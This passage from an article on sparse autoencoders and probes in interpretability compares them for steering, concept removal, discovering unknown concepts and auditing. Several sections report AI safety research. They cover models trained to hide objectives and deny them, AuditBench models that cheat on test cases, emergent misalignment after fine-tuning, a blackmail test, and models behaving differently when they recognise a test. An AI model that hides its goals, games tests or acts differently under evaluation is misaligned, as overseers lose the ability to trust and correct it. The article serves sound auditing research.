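Liu and colleagues also found that as they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. Some random selections from slightly further down the ranking beat the top-ranked set. They attribute this to feature splitting, where several latents share a concept but only some of them get high scores. To address it, they add latents whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, at reduced strength. This raised every success rate they report, by at most about 4.5 percentage points.

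These methods lose much of the appeal of SAEs, because nobody is going to read several hundred latents to understand one steering vector. That may not matter if the aim is only to change the output.

### Removing a concept

Toxicity is a concept people want less of, and for removal an SAE has a real technical advantage. When a latent is inactive, clamping it to 0 changes nothing at all. Removing a probe's direction, by contrast, changes every activation that has any reading along it:

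$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Suppose $w$ is (0.6, 0.8) again and an unrelated token has the activation (2, 0). Its reading is 1.2, so removing the direction changes the activation to (1.28, −0.96). The French legal latent has the same direction but a threshold of 5, so it would be inactive and clamping it would not change the activation. Small accidental readings like this are common because concepts share space in superposition.

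This may help explain one of the clearest wins for SAEs. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from using regular expressions, compact patterns for searching text, when it wrote code. Wu and colleagues describe the SAE results as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Regular expressions are an unusually good target because they look distinctive, they occupy a few tokens, and the rest of the program should stay as it was.

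A probe could have the same advantage if its direction were subtracted only on tokens where its score passes a threshold. The SAE's threshold also has a drawback, because absorption can leave the general latent inactive on some examples of the concept, and clamping that latent would miss those examples.

Removing knowledge is harder. Jørgensen and Hansen list several attempts to use SAEs for this, starting with work by Farrell, Lau and Conmy in 2024. These attempts aimed to find latents for hazardous subjects, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens, and switch them off while keeping the model's other knowledge. But switching off latents only changes the activations, not the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the edit gets the knowledge back. This kind of unlearning therefore protects very little when a model's weights are public, though it could work as a filter for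 a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

The most important use of removal so far is in safety testing, where a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from its internal representation of being tested. In tests where the model had previously shown no misaligned behaviour, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The steering vector with the strongest effect came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

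The steering could also have weakened something else, such as general caution, so that figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Still, the figure makes the original 0 per cent much less reassuring. As a targeted method, the steering required the testers to know which concept they wanted to suppress and to be able to write two prompts that differed in it.

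## Finding what nobody thought to look for

Researchers need to know which concept they are looking for before they can use a probe or a pair of contrasting prompts. Much of the remaining case for SAEs is that they can help when the concept isn't yet known.

### The argument for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Someone detecting harmful intent supplies the concept at the start, whereas someone asking what makes people click on a headline gets a concept as the answer. That concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

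On this view, the 113-task comparison and AxBench are weak evidence about discovery because the researchers chose the concepts in advance. Peng and colleagues contrast these results with two successes.

A 2025 method from Movva and others generates hypotheses about a collection of texts. They train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. They then pick the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example about what readers click on. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the methods it was compared with, including topic models, short word sequences and asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also one of the two lead authors on "Position", so some of the best evidence for that paper's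 argument comes from people making it.

The other success is Anthropic's 2025 research, which used close relatives of SAEs to study how Claude models produce particular answers. When a model added 36 and 59, one latent represented sums of roughly 40 and 50, another represented a final digit of 5, and together they gave 95. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for sums of roughly 40 and 50.

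### Why an unreliable latent can still be useful

Peng and colleagues argue that discovery should be easier because errors matter less when researchers can check the concept afterwards without using the latent. Without an explanation like this, the distinction would only relabel the old results.

Suppose 20 per cent of headlines ask a question, and readers click on 6 per cent of those and 4 per cent of the rest. A latent is active on half of the questions and on nothing else. As a detector, it misses half of all questions and has an AUROC of only 0.75. As a clue, it is nearly as good as a perfect latent. Headlines that activate it have a click rate of 6 per cent, and the average for the others is

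$$\frac{0.1 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 4}{0.9} \approx 4.2$$

The gap is 1.8 percentage points instead of the true 2, so the latent would still stand out. Once the researcher knows to look for questions, people or a language model can mark every headline that contains one, and the researcher no longer needs the SAE.

The check is essential because some latents in a large dictionary will seem to predict clicks by chance. Testing the few best predictors on new headlines would rule out most of these chance matches.

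But checking can only remove false discoveries. It can't reveal a concept that never had a latent, so nobody would learn that the concept was missing. Training for reconstruction tends to leave out rare and weak concepts, which could include the early signs of a model misbehaving. Missing latents are therefore a much bigger problem for discovery than unreliable ones.

### Names a model knows and names it doesn't

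One of the best-known discoveries concerns hallucination, where a model invents facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (ICLR 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and others asked Gemma 2 models about films, songs, cities and sports players. They sorted the names into those the model could recall facts about and those it couldn't, then looked for latents that separated the two groups in all four categories. They found some latents that were active mainly on the first group and others active mainly on the second.

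The researchers tested the latents by using them to steer the chat model. Amplifying a latent for unknown names made the model refuse questions about famous ones. Amplifying a latent for known names made it more likely to make up facts about names it had never learned. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet their latents changed the chat model's refusals. This suggests that chat training made use of a distinction the model already represented.

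Anthropic's 2025 research found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Latents for being unable to answer were active by default, and latents for familiar names suppressed them. A familiar name could suppress the refusal even when the model had no other information about the person, and the model then gave a made-up answer.

This is good evidence about a cause of hallucination, but it doesn't fit neatly into Peng and colleagues' distinction. Ferrando and others had to separate known names from unknown ones before they could search the SAE's dictionary, so they had already specified the concept and collected the labels. Anyone could use those labels to train a linear probe or compute a difference in means. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had also trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly, without an SAE. The SAE work mainly added an account of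 how the model uses this information, including the separate signals for known and unknown names.

### Flaws in datasets

The flaw in DeepMind's harmful-intent data is a clearer case of something nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues listed the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

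They doubted they would have noticed the questions using only linear probes, unless someone had read through the data. A perfect score doesn't show that a probe depends on punctuation. Because the flaw is in the text, the SAE can come from a different model than the one under study. Someone training a detector on a large model that has no SAEs could first run the data through Gemma 2 and its SAEs.

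*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar finding in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A latent that responded mainly to full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Since the detectors in this study used only the last token, this small difference inflated their scores.

The researchers then tried to find the same flaw with an ordinary probe. They ran a logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and read the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation, so the probe led to the same conclusion. This is the usual procedure for naming a latent, applied to a probe's direction.

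Inspecting a probe's top examples takes more work than reading about latents, because someone has to run the probe over a large body of text, while Neuronpedia already has descriptions for many latents. A probe also combines all the cues it uses into one direction. If it relies on full stops, polite phrasing and a favourite word, its top examples may show only the strongest of the three, while a list of latents can show them separately.

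The descriptions can mislead, though. For a task about whether a place is in Italy, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted the label would have reported a flaw that didn't exist. Labels have to be checked against the texts themselves. For something as simple as punctuation, counting which characters appear in each group would probably have been enough from the start.

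A third dataset, CoLA, is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it despite a "grammatical" label really were ungrammatical. A logistic regression also picked out such sentences. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the CoLA label on 25 per cent of them. Human judges who checked the dataset in 2019 disagreed with 13 per cent of the labels, so some of the language models' disagreement probably reflects how they judge grammar.

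The researchers then scored the detectors on only the sentences with apparently wrong labels. The single latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than the logistic regression. This makes sense because a flexible probe trained on wrong labels learns to repeat them, while a probe on a single latent has little to fit beyond a threshold. But the three had about the same accuracy across all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on those with correct labels, which made it more useful for finding suspicious labels than for judging grammar.

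### Two routes to the same misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and others found that narrow training can make a model broadly harmful. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, the models sometimes praised dictators or gave dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They found this by reading the models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic then looked for what had changed inside such models, one with a targeted method and the other with an untargeted one.

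In OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and others used an SAE to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much more active they had become, then steered with the top ones to see which changed the model's behaviour.

The latent with the strongest effect was called the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Other relevant latents related to sarcasm and satire. The results suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice made the model more likely to play a type of character it had already learned from its training text.

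Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) starts from the name of a trait, such as "evil", "sycophancy" or "hallucination". Chen, Arditi and others had a language model write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't.

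"Persona Vectors" tested its vectors by steering with them and by fine-tuning two small open models on many datasets, some of which contained errors in code, medical advice or mathematics. Models whose activations moved further along a trait's vector during fine-tuning showed more of that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

Both methods can find a direction that largely controls the same kind of misbehaviour, but the two studies used different models, so their scores don't show which method is better. Once people knew that narrow training could make models malicious, "evil" was an obvious trait to try, and Anthropic's method could then produce a vector for it without a dictionary.

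With the SAE, OpenAI found that villains' quotations and sarcasm were relevant without having to guess so in advance. A persona vector for "evil" combines whatever separates evil answers from ordinary ones, so it gives much less information about what the change consists of. The obvious alternative to the SAE here is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless answers from a fine-tuned model. Soligo, Turner and others reported in 2025 that removing such a direction greatly reduced the misbehaviour, even in models fine-tuned on other data. That may be enough to control the behaviour, but the SAE seems to have helped explain where it came from.

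### A model with a hidden objective

All these searches began with a visible behaviour or a labelled difference. Anthropic set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and others, 2025). Teams had to work out what was wrong with a model that had learned to hide it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of this model made from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to deny doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

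Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's activations and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. SAE latents helped, but so did semantic search, which returns the passages whose meaning is closest to a query. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search the training data for chocolate and recipes and find the invented documents.

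The two tools may have worked in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that SAEs may have been a complicated interface for semantic search. If the texts used to label a latent come from the model's training data, an auditor who looks up the latent for reward-model bias is reading the documents that reveal that bias. A 2025 follow-up by Bricken and others supports this explanation. Automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training text left out the invented documents.

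In many real audits, searching the training data would work well, because the company that trained the model has it. Searching would be less useful if the harmful documents were extremely rare or if the objective arose from many documents that each looked harmless. An SAE might also fail in those cases, since its training text would contain few direct examples of the concept.

### Finding the objective without the data

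Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text. They trained both a natural language autoencoder and an SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents. An automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. To succeed, the auditor had to work out that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models, not just list odd behaviours.

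Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations across the answer. Some of these descriptions identified the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model bias. The autoencoder had latents for particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

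This is a real advance on a difficult task, but more than five out of six audits still failed. Several features of the test also made it easier than a real audit:

- The auditor's instructions told it to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, so it knew that there was something to find.
- The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located reward-model bias. An autoencoder two-thirds of the way through the model described particular quirks but didn't mention reward models.
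- They had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rules had undervalued such evidence, but the change naturally helped a tool that produces it.

The autoencoder had another advantage over the SAE because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model. The verbalizer had therefore learned about the invented Oxford study before the autoencoder's training began, and its descriptions sometimes named the study. The activation may have clearly represented reward-model bias, or a weaker cue may have led the verbalizer to produce the study's name from its weights. Either would be useful to a real auditor, who would also have the model to copy, but the second possibility makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

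When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it did well with search alone and the autoencoder provided no benefit. The auditor did worse when it could also search data from later training stages, because it assumed that the problem had started there and mostly searched the wrong part. The autoencoder helped in that condition. It was most useful when the auditor had no data or too little idea of where to look, though it didn't reliably help in any condition.

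### A discovery in a real model

The hidden objective was artificial, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe an unplanned problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended with a Russian answer, Russian came up in the descriptions of the activations well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne.

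The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations that switched to five different languages. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so random invention can't easily explain them. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was not English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

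Anyone could see the model's strange answers, and checking the training data for mismatched languages is easy once someone thinks of it. The idea to check came from the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question they could have asked with a targeted tool to get the same result. They also think an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an answer to "does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question suggests an answer.

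Independent checks are more necessary here than with SAEs. An SAE latent comes from a simple calculation on the activation, but the verbalizer is a language model, and its output could include inferences that the original model never made. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. The rate of false claims about the text also stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved, so more of the same training may not reduce it.

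### Unspoken awareness of tests

Anthropic has also used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without writing this down. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Claude didn't blackmail him and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion, but a description called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

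To measure this across many tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model read the descriptions of their activations. They counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. The rate was 16 per cent on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said it suspected a test. It was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent on ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

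These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description has a chance $q$ of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

This is about 5 per cent when $q$ is 0.1 per cent, and about 22 per cent when $q$ is 0.5 per cent. So a rate of 26 per cent doesn't mean that Claude is 26 per cent sure it is in a test, or even that it suspects a test in a quarter of cases. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

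Those comparisons mostly came out as expected. Rewriting test prompts to sound like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 tests, though some of the differences were within the noise. Steering Claude towards its representation of being tested raised the rate on all six tests tried, and steering away lowered it. The steering vector again came from contrasting prompts, a targeted method, and it provided one of the better checks on the untargeted method.

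On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing. The 50 tokens covered a small part of each long response and often missed the passage where Claude voiced its suspicion. Even the tokens right next to such passages had descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion. A low rate of detected awareness is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a situation is real.

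Test awareness was also a known concern by 2026, so this is a case of detecting a known concept, and a method that needs less compute might do as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes might be suitable, and that asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test might also work. They point out that the question could give Claude an idea it hadn't had at the time, and that a deceptive model might lie. A probe avoids both problems, and it could score every token instead of 50.

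### A benchmark with 56 models

One model with one hidden objective can't establish which tools work best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Additional training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour.

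An automated investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are the average success rates for several of them:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator only talks to the model | 35.5 |
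| Text completion with a helper | A second language model writes many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text | 58.0 |
| User sampling with a helper | The audited model writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper | The audited model has to continue from many different first words of an answer | 51.6 |
| The same three without a helper | The investigator writes the inputs itself | 34.5 to 35.0 |
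| Honesty steering | Adds a direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Text completion worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, probably because continuing plain text can reproduce the contents of those documents. If so, text completion succeeded for the same reason as semantic search in the earlier audit. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the investigator then pursued.

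SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The strongest evidence for them came from a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when SAE latents for AI governance and criticism of governments guided its questions. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools with a helper, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. This model was also one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so the 8 successes may overstate how well SAEs work.

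The investigator sometimes had the right clue but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE produced latents closely related to this behavior, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. A more capable investigator might have done better, since the one used, Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model even at the time.

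### What the successful searches had in common

The DeepMind project is the best evidence for Peng and colleagues' distinction, because one team used SAEs for both purposes on the same concept and much the same data. The latents were worse than a probe at detecting harmful intent but still revealed the question marks. A general weakness of SAEs would not explain both results, but the fact that errors matter less in discovery does.

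However, the distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't predict the failures of SAEs in auditing. A hidden objective is a clear example of an unknown concept, yet SAEs added little in AuditBench and didn't reliably help in the repeated Anthropic audit. Tasks involving unknown concepts vary widely in difficulty, and Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs will succeed at every kind of discovery, or that they are useless for known concepts.

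In most of the successes, the researchers had two groups to compare. Movva and others had headlines with more and fewer clicks, Ferrando and others had known and unknown names, DeepMind had harmful and harmless prompts, and OpenAI had a model before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the groups reduced a huge dictionary to a short list that was easy to read. The AuditBench investigator had no such comparison. It received the strongest latents on 50 generic prompts, after a filter for coherence, and had to guess which of them were unusual. A latent for Russian foreign policy is unlikely to be active on a generic prompt.

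Comparing two groups also helps simpler methods. Minder and others found in 2025 that subtracting a model's activations before fine-tuning from those afterwards often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. A language model with access to these differences identified the subject much more accurately than one that could only ask questions. Kempf, Schrodi and others argue in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) that language models can compete with SAEs at describing how two models' outputs differ.

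AuditBench could test this because the original Llama 3.3 is public. The investigator could receive only the latents whose activity on prompts covering many subjects had changed most from the original model. Its results could then be compared with those it gets from subtracting one model's activations from the other's. If it found more of the hidden behaviours with the latents, that would be much better evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery than another example chosen after the fact.

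## Methods that combine the two

Many of the detectors and steering methods described so far used labels only after the SAE was trained, to pick latents. People can also bring in their own concepts at other points, by vetoing latents one by one, choosing the SAE's training text, adding labels to its objective, or training a language model to answer questions about activations.

### Discarding latents by hand

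A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, including cues its builder never wanted. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed letting a person remove those cues. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), needs a classifier built on a language model and general SAEs for that model:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
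2. Read about each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those latents off.

For step 1, let $m$ be the classifier's loss on an example. The effect of removing latent $i$ is the loss with $z_i$ set to 0 minus the loss as it stands. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so the method estimates the effect from the slope of the loss:

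$$\text{effect}_i \approx -z_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

If a latent has a strength of 4 and the slope is −0.05, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.2. To make the estimate more accurate, the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between the latent's actual strength and zero.

The task was to tell from a biography whether its subject was a professor or a nurse, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

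The ordinary probe got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time on the test data, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. From these two figures we can work out its accuracy $a$ on people who fit the training pattern and $b$ on people who don't:

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 0.619, \qquad \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = 0.874$$

This gives $a = 0.993$ and $b = 0.245$. The probe was nearly always right about male professors and female nurses and usually wrong about everyone else.

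Step 1 produced 67 latents. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as latents that promote female-associated words in women's biographies. Discarding these and retraining reduced the match with gender to 52.0 per cent, where 50 would mean that gender had no influence. Here are the test accuracies, in per cent, with some results from a later critique.

| Method | What it needs besides the training labels | Profession | Worst of the four groups |
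|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Nothing | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | A set of concept vectors | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | SAEs and a person's judgement of 67 latents | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | The same | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| SHIFT, discarding only 10 latents at the embedding | The same | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Deleting gendered words | A list of the words | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | Labels for female professors and male nurses | 93.0 | 91.9 |

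Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because essentially none of the neurons were interpretable. The circuit-finding in step 1 may matter less, since *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead ranked latents with a sparse linear classifier, discarded the gender latents by hand and got accuracies comparable to SHIFT's.

Several papers use an automated version of SHIFT to score SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training a probe to predict gender, switching off the latents that contribute most to that probe, and retraining the profession classifier. This requires gender labels, which SHIFT was mainly meant to avoid, so the automated version can test SAEs but doesn't solve the original problem.

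### Deleting the words instead

The critique, a post called *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that this task doesn't require an SAE. An ordinary probe scored 93.7 per cent when trained on the biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted.

That figure comes from a probe at layer 1, whereas SHIFT's classifier used layer 4. At layer 4, word deletion gave only 86.5 per cent, a little below SHIFT without retraining. If someone picked layer 1 for its score on the balanced data, they used labels that the task was meant to exclude. Still, word deletion is so simple that even a roughly equal result counts against using SAEs here.

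The post's results on individual latents are more worrying for SHIFT. Ten of the 55 discarded latents came from the SAE right after the embedding, before the model has combined information from different words. Discarding only the other 45 gave 84 per cent overall and 58.5 per cent on the worst group, and discarding only those ten worked better. Most of SHIFT's success could therefore come from deleting words in a more complicated way, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. Discarding the other 45 still improved a lot on the ordinary probe, but those latents may also have been tracking gendered words.

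An advantage of SHIFT over word deletion is that someone reading the latents might notice a cue they hadn't suspected. But reading the texts that score highest on an ordinary probe can also reveal such cues, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found one, full stops, this way.

### When no data isolate the concept

Marks accepts that word deletion made the task easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He doesn't think this undermines the argument for the method. He isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious cues. He was impressed instead that people can remove a known cue without any labelled data that separate it from the intended concept. The only other technique he knows of that can do this is a concept bottleneck, which restricts a classifier to a set of named concepts.

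Data that would separate two correlated concepts might be missing because the examples of each class come from different sources, so that every difference between the sources predicts the label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also raises a case that matters more for safety. When people train a model by rating its answers, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may predict the ratings equally well. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

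The earlier reply to Marks was that people could put the same effort into building better data, and for gender this is clearly right. A few hundred sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she" would give a difference-in-means direction to remove, and nobody would have to label any biographies. I would have liked the table to include this method, because it is the obvious targeted alternative to SHIFT.

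The reply is also partly right about the overseer. Researchers can write questions where the user believes something false, and Ying and colleagues did roughly this with their sycophantic lies. A probe trained on lies of that kind detected them well. But people can only write such questions when they know the answers, and they would most want the probe for questions that nobody can check. Truth probes often failed to transfer between much more similar settings, so assuming that this one would transfer is risky.

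SHIFT does not need labels that isolate the unwanted concept, but it does need latents that isolate it and a person who can recognise them. Training a sparse autoencoder for reconstruction does not guarantee that such latents will exist or be recognisable.

It is also unclear how much SHIFT relies on data that could separate the good classifier from the bad one. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* distinguishes a hard version of the problem, with no task examples on which the two classifiers would disagree, from a relaxed version, where such examples exist but are unlabeled. A commenter there pointed out that SHIFT's SAEs and their interpretations come from a large body of general text, which presumably contains many female professors. The reply was that the latents would be about as easy to interpret using only the biographies in the training set.

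Even if that is true, the SAEs could still learn separate latents for gender and profession from text in which the two vary independently. The untargeted half of the method seems to help because general text often contains distinctions that a small labelled dataset lacks. It would help less with distinctions that are also rare in general text, and the difference between pleasing an overseer and behaving well may be one of these.

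The critique suggests that using SHIFT to improve Apollo's deception probe would be a better test. Researchers could discard latents that respond to the instruction to deceive and keep any that respond to deception itself. If the trimmed probe did better on lies the model was not instructed to tell, that would be much stronger evidence than any result on the biographies.

### SAEs trained on one subject

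A general SAE may have no latent for a rare concept. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's earlier work. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

One remedy is to train the SAE only on text about the subject of interest. The subject's concepts are more common in that text, so latents for them lower the training loss more.

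O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at the same L0. A linear function of the activation also predicted less of their remaining error, which suggests that they had missed fewer concepts that correspond to directions. Some of the latents were specific, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

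About 94 per cent of the "medical text" they trained on came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and all the examples had the same layout. An SAE should reconstruct the kind of text it was trained on better than a general SAE does, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format of exam questions, and hospital notes would be a harder test.

More suitable training text helps an SAE learn rare concepts but not weak ones, and an SAE can miss weak concepts while still explaining a high share of the variance. O'Neill and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires.

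*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also trains specialised SAEs for rare concepts and tests them with SHIFT on the biographies. The extra latents accounted for some of the effects on the classifier that a general SAE had left in its reconstruction error. But the researchers chose which latents to discard by their effect on the balanced data, so this experiment doesn't show that a person could have chosen them without labels.

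Training an SAE on text about one subject requires no labels, only a decision about which text to include. Researchers can still discover concepts they didn't anticipate within that subject, but few outside it. For a medical concept with good labels, there is little reason to expect an SAE trained on medical text to beat a plain probe, since DeepMind's SAEs didn't do so even after fine-tuning on conversations. Such an SAE is probably more useful for finding out which medical concepts a model represents when nobody has a list.

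### Adding labels to the objective

Builders can make sure that a dictionary contains a wanted concept by rewarding it during training. The simplest way is to reserve a latent for each labelled concept and add a classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 + \gamma \sum_{j \in C} \ell(y_j, z_j)$$

Here $C$ is the set of labelled concepts, $y_j$ indicates whether concept $j$ is present, $\ell$ penalises any mismatch between a latent and its label, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to the labels.

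In the simplified model, the weak concept's latent added 0.36 more to the sparsity penalty than it removed from the reconstruction error each time it was active. With labels, training keeps the latent if the label term penalizes inactivity on a labelled example by more than that. The labels should also discourage absorption. Leaving a "starts with S" latent inactive on "short" would lower the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$, but it would increase the label term.

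The reserved latent's encoder weights are a linear probe trained jointly with the rest of the dictionary. A separate probe trained on the same labels should detect the concept at least as well, because it doesn't also have to help with reconstruction. The benefits of reserving a latent are that it provides a decoder direction for the concept and that the unlabelled latents remain available for discovering other concepts.

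*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) develops this idea for a finished SAE. The method prunes some of the SAE's latents and adds one new unit for each concept on a user's list, leaving out concepts that the remaining latents already cover. Training then has three goals:

- The new units should recover the reconstruction quality lost in the pruning.
- Each unit's reading should match an automatic estimate of how strongly its concept is present.
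- The readings should still match after a full cycle of decoding and encoding again, which is meant to make the units useful for steering.

The automatic estimates replace hand-made labels, so a user can add a concept just by naming it. But any mistakes in those estimates carry over to the units, and a plain probe could be trained on the same estimates.

Labels can also guide an SAE without naming any concepts. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains TopK SAEs on embeddings of medical queries and documents, where the only labels are which documents answer which query. Alongside the reconstruction loss, it uses a loss called InfoNCE, which in its usual form is

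$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_d e^{s(q,\,d)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the codes of a query $q$ and a document $d$, $d^+$ is the right document, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between documents. With $\tau = 1$ and three candidate documents, the loss is 1.10 if all three are equally similar to the query. It falls to 0.24 if the right document has a similarity of 2 and the others 0.

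This pushes the SAE to keep information that matters for search, even if it contributes little to reconstruction. The latents still have to be interpreted afterwards, so the method largely keeps the SAE's ability to discover concepts. Search using the original embeddings is the equivalent of a plain probe here, and the aim is to match its performance with a readable code rather than improve on it.

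### Finding concepts first and training probes on them

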